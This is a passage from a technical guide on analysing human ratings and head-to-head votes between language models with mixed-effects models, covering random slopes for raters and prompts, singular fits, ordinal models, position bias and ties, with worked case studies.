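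Instead, the team could draw five answers per prompt from each model and have two raters judge each pair. Each pair is then a separate item, nested in its prompt, and the total stays at 1,000 votes. If half of the prompt variance in the example were due to which answers happened to be drawn, the standard error would fall only from 3.8 to 3.7 points, because most of it comes from differences between raters. More importantly, the team could estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from individual answers.

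Automatic tests gain far more from extra answers, since grading each one takes almost no effort. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging over many answers reduces the smallest significant difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang also warns that lowering the randomness of the answers can change a model's average score, so the team should sample answers with the settings users will have.

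Resampling answers from one trained model doesn't show how much results would vary if the model were trained again. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, drew five answers to each of 50 prompts because retraining every model was too expensive. Its win rates varied by a few points, but it acknowledges that this leaves out variation between training runs, which can matter more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with different seeds and found about twice the variance that a test score's usual error bar accounts for.

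### Blocks of raters and prompts

Raters seldom have time to judge every prompt, so the team has to decide who judges what. It can divide the prompts into blocks and give each block to a small group of raters, who all judge everything in it. Steen and Markert made 20 blocks of five documents and assigned three raters to each, with no rater or document in more than one block. An analyst can therefore average the scores in each block and apply a simple test to the 20 independent averages. But as in any nested design, the analyst can't tell whether a block scored low because its raters were harsh or because its documents were hard.

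Assigning each rater to several blocks solves this problem. For English–German, Riley and colleagues used seven blocks of about 26 documents, with three raters per block and three blocks per rater. The table shows one arrangement with these numbers, in which every pair of raters shares exactly one block.

| Block | Raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Dina |
| 2 | Ben, Chen, Eva |
| 3 | Chen, Dina, Finn |
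| 4 | Dina, Eva, Gus |
| 5 | Eva, Finn, Ana |
| 6 | Finn, Gus, Ben |
| 7 | Gus, Ana, Chen |

An analyst can compare any two of these raters directly on the same prompts. The English–Chinese study had only two blocks, each with its own three raters, so raters in different blocks had no documents in common and can't be compared this way.

Blocks also limit how much any one person judges. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work, although this slows the study because fast raters have to stop. Without a limit, one rater may cast half the votes, as in the earlier example where ten raters were worth about three. An analyst can give that rater less weight afterwards but can't recover the votes other people would have cast.

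Riley and colleagues also recommend that the same rater judge all the systems' outputs for a given input, so that the rater's leniency cancels out when the systems are compared. For head-to-head votes, the software should randomise which model appears on the left. If model A is always on the left, a habit of choosing the left answer can't be told apart from a preference for A. The software should also shuffle the prompts for each rater, because if everyone sees them in the same order, the effect of fatigue on the last few scores can't be separated from the effect of hard prompts.

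### What to record

Most of this information costs almost nothing to save during the study, and much of it is impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | What an analyst can't do without it |
|---|---|
| A permanent code for each rater | Estimate how much raters differ, or correct the standard error for repeated raters |
| A code for each prompt and block | Estimate how much prompts differ, or match the models' scores on the same prompt |
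| The training run behind each output, with its seeds | Separate the effect of a method from luck in training |
| A code for each output, with the sampling settings | Tell a model's weakness on a prompt from one bad answer |
| The side, order and time of each judgement | Test for a preference for one side, or for fatigue |
| Each rater's relevant background | Weight the results to another population, or check whether groups disagree |
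| Every individual vote, including ties and skips | Fit any of the models that separate raters from prompts |

A rater's code has to stay the same across sessions. Petrova and colleagues let people take part in several rounds, and a new code each time would have made one participant look like several independent ones. A random code is enough for the analysis and keeps the person's name out of the data.

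Many raters must also judge more than once if a study is to estimate how much individuals within the same group differ. Petrova and colleagues collected 119,890 judgements on five questions, or about one comparison per participant. With so few repeats, repeated raters add little to the standard error, but individual differences are hard to estimate.

Teams should publish individual votes instead of a majority verdict for each prompt. A majority verdict treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous vote, which hides disagreement between raters and can exaggerate the lead. If five raters vote independently and each has a 55% chance of choosing B on every prompt, B wins the majority on 59% of prompts. Readers who see only the verdicts can't recover the 55% unless they assume that raters and prompts don't differ. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by releasing nearly 140,000 separate ratings.

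## Analysing rating scores with crossed random effects

When raters score answers on a scale, analysts usually estimate the difference between models with a linear mixed model, which is a regression with both fixed and random effects. For the imagined study of models A and B, the equation has the same parts as Ana's two ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁x + rater intercept + item intercept + (rater slope + item slope) × x + rater-by-item + residual

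Here x is −0.5 for an answer from A and +0.5 for an answer from B, so b₁ is B's average lead. A rater's intercept is their leniency, and their slope is their lean. An item's intercept shows how easy the prompt is, and its slope shows how far B's lead on that prompt differs from the average. In Ana's case b₁ is 0.2, her slope is 0.6 and the prompt's slope is 0.4. These add up to 1.2, which lowers A's score by 0.6 and raises B's by 0.6.

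The software treats the intercepts and slopes as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. Ratings from 20 raters can therefore support a statement about the wider population those raters came from.

### Fitting the model and reading the output

Many analysts fit these models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The formula for the study is:

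```
score ~ x + (1 + x | rater) + (1 + x | item) + (1 | rater:item)
```

The 1 stands for an intercept, so `(1 + x | rater)` gives each rater an intercept and a slope. The last term covers a rater's reaction to both answers to a prompt, such as Ana's objection to any advice on tenancy. The program can estimate this term only because each rater scores two answers to the same prompt.

The table shows invented output for the study with 20 raters and 200 prompts, in which B leads by 0.2 points.

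| Line of output | Variance | SD | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 | Leniency: two thirds of raters score within 0.55 points of the average rater |
| Rater, x | 0.25 | 0.50 | Lean: about one rater in three prefers A, although B leads on average |
| Item, intercept | 0.15 | 0.39 | Difficulty of the prompts |
| Item, x | 0.16 | 0.40 | A is better on about three prompts in ten |
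| Rater:item, intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 | A rater's reaction to both answers to one prompt |
| Residual | 0.50 | 0.71 | Everything else, including a rater's reaction to a single answer |

The program also prints the correlation between raters' intercepts and slopes. A negative correlation could mean that generous raters, who already score A near the top of the scale, have little room to score B higher.

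These interpretations depend on how the analyst codes x. If A is coded 0 and B is coded 1, a rater's intercept is their leniency towards A alone. Coding them −1 and +1 instead makes the slope variance a quarter as large for the same rater preferences between A and B.

The variances also determine the standard error of B's lead. Five raters score each prompt, so there are 1,000 pairs of ratings, and each pair has two residuals:

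variance of the lead = 0.25/20 + 0.16/200 + (2 × 0.50)/1,000 = 0.0143

The standard error is therefore 0.12, which gives a t-value of 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.11. None of the three intercept variances appears in this calculation. The raters' slopes account for 87% of the total, because there are only 20 raters to average over.

The lme4 package prints the t-value without a p-value. To get one, Barr and colleagues recommend a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the full model with that of a model that omits b₁ but keeps all the random slopes. This test relies on a large-sample approximation, so with few raters it is safer to use a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom reflect the number of raters, as the add-on package lmerTest does.

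A team should publish the variances as well as the p-value. Published papers rarely give the seven numbers that Card and colleagues need to simulate a new study with the same kind of ratings: the baseline score, the difference between the models, and the variances for workers, workers by model, items, items by model and the residual.

### Why the slopes decide the test

Suppose the analyst leaves out the slopes and writes `(1 | rater)` and `(1 | item)` instead. The variation in lean doesn't disappear from the data. It moves into the residual, which the program divides by the number of pairs:

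variance of the lead = (0.25 + 0.16 + 1.00)/1,000 = 0.0014

The standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.04 and the t-value rises from 1.7 to 5.3. B's lead is still 0.2 points, but the evidence for it now looks overwhelming. The rater intercept doesn't help, because a rater's leniency already cancels out when the same rater scores both models.

Barr and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each of several designs to measure how omitting random slopes affects false positives. In one design, 24 people responded to 24 items, both conditions used the same items, and there was no true difference between conditions. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 50% of experiments when the model had only random intercepts, and in 5.6% when it also had random slopes. With 12 items, the rates were 44% and 5.9%, so adding items made the intercept-only test worse.

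The intercept-only model also seemed much better at detecting real differences, with a power of 94% against 61% for the model with slopes. But when Barr and colleagues tightened its significance threshold to bring false positives down to 5%, its power fell to 53%, below the 59% of the model with slopes.

A small rater intercept variance can also hide disagreement between raters about the models. Suppose one rater always gives model A a 5 and model B a 3, while another gives A a 3 and B a 5. Both raters average 4, so the intercept variance is zero, but they prefer different models.

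In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) analysed 18,630 scores that nine raters gave, on ten criteria, to code written by GPT 3.5, GPT 4.0 and Llama 3.1 70B for 207 statistical tasks. Their mixed model had a rater intercept but no rater slope. The intercept variance was 0.0014 and the residual variance 2.80, and they took the small intercept variance as evidence of high consistency among the raters.

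The figures show that the raters were about equally lenient, at least after quality controllers had reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies. They don't show whether the raters preferred the same language models. Comparing the two variances doesn't show this either, because the statistical model has no term for tasks, so the residual includes the large differences between tasks on which the code worked and tasks on which it failed. Each criterion also had only three raters, so even a statistical model with rater-specific slopes would have estimated these preferences poorly.

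In the same mixed model, GPT 4.0 scored significantly higher than GPT 3.5, by 0.06 points per score (standard error 0.03). When Song and colleagues added up the ten criteria and resampled the totals for the 207 tasks, the difference was the same size, but its 95% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.27 points per score, nearly four times as wide as the mixed model's. The resampled interval may be too wide, because its width is what one would expect if the two language models had attempted different tasks. But the mixed model's interval is certainly too narrow, because the mixed model assumes that scores on the same piece of code are independent once each rater's average is removed.

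### The emoji audit

*Two Emojis of Difference*, a September 2026 study of emoji summaries, shows how much the choice can change a published result. Three Bangla speakers rated the output of eight systems for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings with none missing. With complete data, analysis of variance (ANOVA), an older method, leads to much the same tests as a mixed model. ANOVA calculates a mean square, the squared variation per degree of freedom, for each source of variation.

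| Source | Mean square | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| System | 11.85 | Differences between the systems' average ratings, whatever their cause |
| System-by-rater | 20.25 | Raters who lean towards different systems |
| Residual | 0.64 | Everything specific to one rating |

An F-test divides the system mean square by another mean square that represents the noise. Dividing by the residual gives F = 18.62, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Researchers do roughly the same thing when they average the three raters' scores and run a paired test over sentences. This would be the right comparison if the claim covered only these three raters.

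If the claim covers other raters too, the test must allow for raters' preferences for particular systems. With only three raters, these preferences don't average out, so even equally good systems would get different average scores. The system-by-rater mean square measures how large these differences should be. Dividing the system mean square by it gives F = 0.59 and p = 0.76. Equally good systems would give an F of about 1, so the averages differ slightly less than expected from the raters' preferences alone. This test still ignores variation in how systems do on different sentences, so a test that also generalised to other sentences would give an even smaller F.

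The 19 significant differences between pairs of systems disappear for the same reason when the annotators are treated as the sample. All three annotators agreed on the better system in only five of the 28 pairs, fewer than the seven or so expected if each had chosen by tossing a coin.

These results don't show that the systems are equal, because there were only three raters. The interaction mean square gives a typical standard error of √(2 × 20.25/870), or 0.22 points, for the difference between two systems. With three raters, a t-test needs a t-value of 4.3 for significance, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 points. The best and worst of the eight systems were only 0.34 points apart. Some pairs have smaller standard errors, but the tests were still unlikely to find any significant differences. Even a test that pools the interaction over all eight systems would need a true difference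 of about 0.65 points for 80% power.

The audit also found a likely reason for the disagreement. One annotator gave 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference for length. The systems that produced more emojis therefore did especially well with the first annotator. Barr and colleagues suggest searching for such explanations whenever slopes are large and the main result is unclear, as long as researchers report the search as exploratory.

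#### How many raters would be enough?

A generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8. In a crossed study with fixed numbers of raters and sentences, it is:

G = S/(S + L/raters + P/sentences + E/(raters × sentences))

S is the variance of the systems' true averages, L is the system-by-rater variance, P is the system-by-sentence variance and E is the residual variance. Rater leniency and sentence difficulty don't appear because they affect every system equally. After estimating these variances, a researcher can put in other numbers of raters and sentences to see how G would change. Generalizability theorists call this a decision study.

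*Two Emojis of Difference* reports G = 0.336 for the existing design and concludes that 27 annotators would bring it to 0.8. But these figures don't fit the mean squares. The usual estimate of S subtracts the interaction mean square from the system mean square and divides by the number of ratings per system:

S = (11.85 − 20.25)/870 = −0.010

Analysts normally set a negative variance estimate to zero, because a variance can't be negative. G is then also zero, and adding raters would not raise it.

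The published figures seem to use the raw variance of the eight systems' averages, 0.0119, in place of S. With L = (20.25 − 0.64)/290 = 0.068, this substitution reproduces both 0.336 and the 27 annotators. The raw variance already includes the effects of lean and chance, so the calculation counts part of the noise as real differences. It would typically give a G of nearly 0.5 for eight equally good systems. The reported 0.336 is lower, so it is not evidence of reliable differences.

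The number 27 therefore depends on an S that the data don't support. An S of 0.0119 means the systems' true averages have an SD of 0.11 points. If the true SD were 0.05, the study would need more than 100 raters to reach 0.8. L is also uncertain because it comes from only three people.

The audit's advice to add raters instead of sentences doesn't depend on S. Lean contributes L divided by the number of raters, so only adding raters reduces its contribution. Even with the audit's own value of S, an unlimited number of sentences would raise G only from 0.336 to about 0.35.

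### How many slopes to include

Barr and colleagues advise researchers who are testing a planned hypothesis to include every random slope the design allows, which they call the maximal model. Raters need a slope for model if each rater scores several answers from each model. Prompts need one if both models answer each prompt and several raters score the answers. If only one rater scores each prompt, the analysis can't separate the prompt's slope from the residual. If each rater sees only one model, there is no rater slope to estimate.

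Some researchers instead keep a slope only if the data show that it is needed. Barr and colleagues object that small studies often fail to detect slopes that exist. A researcher who drops such a slope gets a smaller standard error because the study was too small to detect it.

In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied that including unnecessary slopes can reduce power. They simulated response times for 50 people and 20 items. When neither people nor items varied in their response to the condition, the maximal model detected a real effect in 36% of experiments, compared with 46% for the intercept-only model. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3%, below the intended 5%.

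As a compromise, Matuschek and colleagues suggest starting with the maximal model and removing terms one at a time, stopping when a removal makes the fit significantly worse. They set the significance level at 0.2 because the usual 0.05 would remove too many terms. When slopes were small, this procedure had more power than the maximal model, and its false-positive rate was about as high as the maximal model's at its worst. They say they are not proposing a new rule for everyone.

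The two sets of simulations agree on most points. Barr and colleagues also found that removing slopes in a careful order kept false positives close to 5%, although the rate rose when slopes were small but real. The main disagreement is over whether the gain in power justifies the extra choices, which a researcher could make partly to get a preferred result. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes researchers in the field as still divided between the two approaches.

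The dispute matters less for comparisons of language models, because raters often differ widely in how much they favour one system over another. In the simulation with 50 people, removing terms helped mainly when the slopes had an SD below 40 milliseconds, or 13% of the residual SD. In the emoji audit, the rater slopes for the difference between two systems had an SD of 0.37 points, or 46% of the residual SD. The rater slope should therefore stay in the model even if a preliminary test suggests dropping it. A team can be more flexible about the item slope, because its variance is divided by the number of prompts, but should set the rule for dropping it before seeing the results.

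The number of models makes a bigger practical difference. With two models, each group of random effects has only two variances and a correlation. With eight, giving every rater a separate effect for each model means estimating 36 variances and correlations for raters and another 36 for items. A simpler formula uses one variance for lean across all the models:

```
score ~ model + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:model) +
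        (1 | item) + (1 | item:model) + (1 | rater:item)
```

This corresponds closely to the ANOVA in the emoji audit. It assumes that raters disagree equally about all the models, which would be wrong if, for example, one model had an unusually divisive style.

### What to do with a singular fit

A fit is singular when the program estimates a variance as exactly zero, a correlation as exactly 1 or −1, or some combination of random effects as having no variation. A singular fit usually means the data contain too little information for the number of random effects in the model.

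The problem can be hard to see in larger models. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reanalysed an experiment with 56 people and 32 items, for which the maximal model has 72 variances and correlations. The program found a solution after 39,004 steps, and no single estimate looked wrong. But a principal components analysis showed that four of the eight dimensions accounted for all the variation between people, and five of the eight for all the variation between items. They cut the model from 16 variances to three without a significantly worse fit, and the conclusions about the experiment stayed the same.

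The estimated variance of the raters' slopes can be zero even when individual raters lean towards one model or the other. Suppose three raters compare two models, and lean doubles the true variance of the estimated difference between them. The estimated lean variance will be zero in about 39% of such studies, and in about one in eight if there are ten raters.

The analyst first checks whether some raters scored very few answers from one of the models. Barr and colleagues say that removing or replacing these raters may be better than removing an important slope. The analyst then drops the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which barely changed the false-positive rate in Barr and colleagues' simulations. In lme4, this takes two bars instead of one, as in `(1 + x || rater)`. Bates and colleagues warn that this works as expected only when x is numeric, so the −0.5 and +0.5 coding is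 useful here too.

If the fit is still singular, the analyst should drop the terms that matter least to the comparison. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants across many laboratories, removed the terms of least theoretical importance first. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* instead left out all the slopes after singular fits with 24 items per translation direction. In a comparison of language models, leaving out all the slopes would bring back the false positives they are meant to prevent.

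Keeping the rater slope in the formula doesn't help if its estimated variance is zero, because the standard error is then the same as without it. One alternative is to calculate each rater's average difference between the two models and run a t-test on those averages. The test accounts for variation in how much raters favor one model over the other, without estimating it separately, but it doesn't account for the choice of prompts when all the raters judge the same ones.

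Another option is a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each variance and updates it with the data. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) describes a perception study in which lme4 could fit only an intercept for each participant, while a Bayesian version of the full model worked. The Bayesian estimates suggested that all the random effects varied, so lme4 probably didn't fail for lack of variation. However, Bayesian estimates of a variance are always above zero, so the analyst has to look at how much of the estimated range lies close to zero. With only a few raters, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting range. Bates and colleagues add that Bayesian methods with vague starting assumptions can't fix a model that is too complex for the data.

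### Ratings as ordered categories

A linear model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it can predict scores above 5. This matters most when ratings pile up at one end of the scale. An ordered-logit model uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that raters have a continuous impression of quality and that four thresholds divide it into the five scores. Steen and Markert used this model for their summary ratings:

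log-odds of a score of c or lower = threshold c − (b₁x + rater terms + item terms)

The rater and item terms are the same intercepts and slopes as before. The table shows the scores to expect with thresholds of −3, −1.6, 0 and 2, when the sum in brackets is 0 and when it is 0.5.

| Sum in brackets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 12% | 33% | 38% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 8% | 27% | 44% | 18% |

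Adding 0.5 multiplies the odds of scoring above any given threshold by the same amount, e^0.5 or about 1.65. The share of 4s and 5s rises from 50% to 62%. The R package ordinal fits the model with almost the same formula, once the analyst has marked the scores as ordered categories:

```
clmm(score ~ x + (1 + x | rater) + (1 + x | item))
```

All the estimates are now on the log-odds scale, so an analyst can't compare them directly with variances from a linear model. The output doesn't list a residual variance because the model fixes it at about 3.3. The same approach works for head-to-head votes, with two categories instead of five.

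In Steen and Markert's coherence ratings, the summariser BART averaged 5.25 out of 7, significantly higher than all the others. The reference summaries averaged 4.33 and another summariser 4.17, but this difference was not significant. The systems were harder to separate on repetition, where most scores were 7.

Ordinal models need random slopes as much as linear ones do, but Barr and colleagues report that maximal models more often fail to fit when the data are categorical. They are also less sure that unnecessary slopes are harmless with such data. If an ordinal model with slopes won't fit, a linear model with slopes is usually a better choice than an ordinal model without them, because leaving out the slopes can do far more damage than treating unequal steps on the scale as equal.

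#### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, often use the many-facet Rasch model for the same kind of data. It gives each output, criterion and rater a position on one scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this version for the OpenAI summaries:

log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for k

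Severity is the opposite of leniency. If a summary's quality is 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0, the rater's severity is 0.5 and their threshold for a 4 is 0.2, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The rater is then about 1.35 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3.

The Rasch model gives each rater their own thresholds, whereas Steen and Markert's model uses one set for everyone. The Rasch model can therefore distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale, whose thresholds are far apart. One of the 15 raters of the OpenAI summaries stood out for avoiding the ends. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest checking such raters' work and retraining them if necessary.

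In its basic form, however, the model has no term for lean, a rater's tendency to favour one language model over another. Each rater has a single severity that applies to every language model's answers, so it corresponds to the rater intercept in a mixed model. To test a difference between language models, an analyst has to add an interaction between rater and language model. The standard analysis also estimates a severity for each rater in the pool instead of a variance across a population of raters. This is useful for monitoring raters during data collection, but a claim about how other raters would score the language models still needs random slopes.

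## Analysing head-to-head votes between two models

A head-to-head vote has only two outcomes, so the usual analysis is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a vote for B:

log-odds of a vote for B = b₀ + rater + item

The intercept b₀ is B's overall advantage, and it is zero if the two models are equally good. The rater and item effects come from normal distributions centred on zero, as in the rating models. If b₀ is 0.2, Ana's effect is 0.5 and the item's effect is −0.3, the log-odds are 0.4 and Ana has a 60% chance of voting for B. Near 50%, a change in log-odds divided by four is roughly the change in probability, so a rater SD of 0.4 corresponds to about 10 percentage points. In lme4 the formula is:

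```
glmer(vote_B ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | item), family = binomial)
```

Each vote already compares A with B, so the rater intercept in this formula represents the rater's lean toward one model. In the rating models, that lean was a slope. A regression with only random intercepts is therefore safe for votes but not for ratings.

*PLURAL* uses this formula, with one more intercept for country. It estimates a 66% win probability against the untuned baseline, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 72%. The 104 evaluators in that comparison each judged ten prompts, drawn from the 36 on which an automatic score differed most between the two models, so the result may not hold for ordinary prompts.

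### The side on which an output appears

Some raters favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last. The analyst can add a variable s, equal to +0.5 when B is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right:

```
glmer(vote_B ~ s + (1 + s || rater) + (1 | item), family = binomial)
```

The coefficient of s is the average bias toward the left side, and the random slope lets that bias vary between raters. The intercept is then B's advantage averaged over the two sides.

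What the rater intercept means depends on how votes are coded. If the outcome is "chose the left answer" instead of "chose B", `(1 | rater)` measures a rater's preference for the left side, and a rater's lean toward one model needs a separate term. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) coded their data by position in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. Their listeners heard two synthetic voices speak the same line and chose one. The regression includes an overall preference for the first or second clip, lets that preference vary by listener, and has a separate random effect for each listener's view of each speech system. The researchers also played every comparison in both orders, to different listeners, to separate a clip's quality from the effect of its position.

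People's side preferences seem to be small on average. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. The model in the first position won 49.94% of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. An effect of that size would add about 2.5 points to a model's win rate if its responses were always second, but only half a point if they were second for 60% of the items.

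Individual raters can have strong position biases even when the average bias is zero. If half the raters favour the response on the left and half favour the one on the right just as strongly, their biases cancel out in the average but still add noise to every comparison.

### Ties

Suppose a study allows ties, and 100 votes divide into 35 for B, 25 for A and 40 ties. Dropping the ties gives B 58% of the remaining 60 votes. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss gives B 55% of all 100. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes this second method as a common heuristic. An ordinary logistic regression on the half-counts overstates the chance variation, because a tie's score of one half is never far from the average.

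A third option keeps the tie as its own category. Call the sum b₀ + rater + item d, and let t be half the width of a zone in which the rater can't separate the answers:

log-odds of a vote for B = d − t

log-odds of a vote for B or a tie = d + t

In the example, d is 0.24 and t is 0.86 if rater and item effects are ignored. Rao and Kupper proposed this model in 1967. It is an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, so the `clmm` function used for ratings can fit it, with the votes in the order A, tie, B. The output has two thresholds and no intercept, and b₀ is minus the average of the thresholds.

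Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Rao and Kupper had in mind judges who can't detect small differences, while Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two competitors' strengths. For a single pair of models, without rater or item effects, Davidson's model estimates that ratio as 35 to 25, the same as if the ties were dropped.

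Both statistical models treat a tie as a sign that the two competitors are close, which is doubtful for language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets of public votes in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. Language models with similar ratings tied barely more often than those with very different ratings. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the prompts GPT-4.1 labelled easiest and 35% more likely on those it labelled most objective. Dropping ties therefore gives more weight to harder and more subjective prompts. A team that allows ties should publish the shares of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can see how much the result depends on how ties are handled.

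A team can also forbid ties. If undecided raters then pick at random, the 40 ties split about evenly and B gets about 55%, the same as when each tie counts as half a win for each model. But raters who give two responses the same score may still prefer one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

### Seven raters and sixty pairs of stories

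*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tested whether models trained to reason at length write better short stories. Seven students of English and psychology each read 60 pairs of stories and had to choose one story from each pair. The study compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o twice, once letting GPT-5 decide how long to reason and once setting its reasoning effort to high. It also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. Each comparison used 20 pairs, so it produced 140 votes on each of six questions, which covered overall preference and five qualities such as empathy and engagement.

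The table shows the results for overall preference. The Wilson interval is a standard interval for a share of independent votes. The variances are on the log-odds scale.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | Wilson interval | Mixed-model interval | Rater variance | Pair variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (own choice of effort) v GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52% to 68% | 43% to 78% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
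| GPT-5 (high effort) v GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55% to 70% | 46% to 81% | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 v DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 35% to 51% | 27% to 58% | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Both mixed-model intervals for GPT-5's win rate include 50%. They are more than twice as wide as the intervals from the pooled votes, which would give GPT-5 two significant wins, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.002. The individual raters' win rates for GPT-5 show why the mixed-model intervals are wider.

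| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (own choice of effort) | 30% | 55% | 55% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 45% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

With 20 votes per rater, chance alone would produce an SD of about 11 points across raters, but the SDs here are 20 and 21. Raters' preferences on the two sets of stories also had a correlation of 0.79. The second comparison is weak confirmation of the first, because the same people with the same tastes voted in both. Averaging each rater's two rates gives GPT-5 61.4% with a standard error of 7.3 points, barely smaller than the 7.5 and 7.9 points from the separate comparisons.

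The study fitted the regression 18 times, once for each question in each comparison. The rater variance exceeded the pair variance in 12 fits, ten of which involved GPT-5. Even if the variances were equal, raters would contribute more uncertainty than pairs, because the study divides the rater variance by seven raters and the pair variance by 20 pairs.

Six fits were singular, with an estimated pair variance of exactly zero, including both fits for overall preference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. This doesn't show that win rates were the same for every pair, because seven votes per pair give little information about how pairs differ. In one pair from the high-effort comparison, all seven raters preferred GPT-5's story. But with the win rates in the table, a set of 20 pairs would include at least one unanimous pair about 40% of the time even if the pairs didn't differ.

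Estimating the pair variance as zero does little harm here. If the true pair variance were 0.30, as estimated for DeepSeek, the interval for GPT-5 would be only about 7% wider. Estimating the rater variance as zero would have cut the interval's width nearly in half.

Every rater saw a given pair in the same order, so the pair effect also includes any preference for one side. If most raters favour the left, GPT-5 will seem to have written better in the pairs where it was on the left.

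As a check, the researchers recalculated the win rates after redrawing the pairs at random with replacement, and separately after redrawing the raters. The 95% interval excluded 50% for ten of the 18 results when they redrew pairs, but for only five when they redrew raters, the same number as in the mixed model. GPT-5 led GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of the redraws of pairs. This is strong evidence only that these seven people would prefer GPT-5's stories on other premises too.

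Four of the five results from the mixed model favour GPT-5, on empathy (in both comparisons), emotional effect and engagement. The fifth favours DeepSeek-R1 on emotional effect. The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests, and about one interval in 18 would exclude 50% by chance if no models differed. The two empathy results are the most convincing because they agree and neither lower limit is close to 50%.

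### The typical rater and the average rater

Converting b₀ from log-odds to a probability gives B's win rate for a typical rater on a typical item, where both the rater and item effects are zero. This differs from B's average win rate over all raters and items. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* points out that this distinction affects regression coefficients for binary outcomes but not for continuous ones such as ratings.

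For the first GPT-5 comparison, the typical rater's win rate is about 60.8%, or 0.44 in log-odds, and the SD across raters is 0.70 in log-odds. A rater one SD above the typical rater chooses GPT-5 76% of the time, which is 15 points higher, and a rater one SD below chooses it 43% of the time, which is 17 points lower. The drop is larger because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less as it gets closer to 100%. The average win rate across raters is therefore closer to 50% than the typical rater's.

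Iparragirre, Barrio and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data*, give an approximate conversion:

average log-odds = typical log-odds / √(1 + 0.346 × variance)

The variance is the sum of the rater and item variances. For GPT-5, the formula gives average log-odds of 0.44/√(1 + 0.346 × 0.49) = 0.41, which matches the observed win rate of 60.0%. The gap between the typical and average win rates grows with the variances. On empathy in the high-effort comparison, the variances add up to 1.18, so an average win rate of 69.3% corresponds to a typical one of about 72.4%. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern, 2016) warns that such conversion factors are not exact and proposes a regression whose coefficients describe the average directly.

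The story-writing study reports the average win rate with an interval for the typical win rate. The mismatch is harmless here, because converting the interval to one for the average only changes it from 43% to 78% into about 44% to 76%. The conversion never changes whether an interval includes 50%, because a typical win rate of 50% is also an average of 50%.

Most readers want the average, since it describes how often people will prefer B. The typical value instead relates to how many people lean each way. With b₀ at 0.44 and a rater SD of 0.70, about 73% of similar raters would lean towards GPT-5. Papers should state which of the two they report, as Girard and colleagues do. They give probabilities for a typical listener when comparing speech systems with each other, and averages when comparing them with human actors.

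### What seven raters can support

With only seven raters, an average win rate has to be far from 50% to be good evidence of what other people would prefer. If raters' win rates have an SD of 20 points, the average must exceed about 68% to be significant in a t-test on the seven rates. A sign test, which only counts how many raters lean each way, is even stricter. It gives p = 0.016 if all seven lean the same way, but p = 0.125 if one dissents. In the high-effort comparison, two of the seven leaned towards GPT-4o, so the result would not be significant on a sign test.

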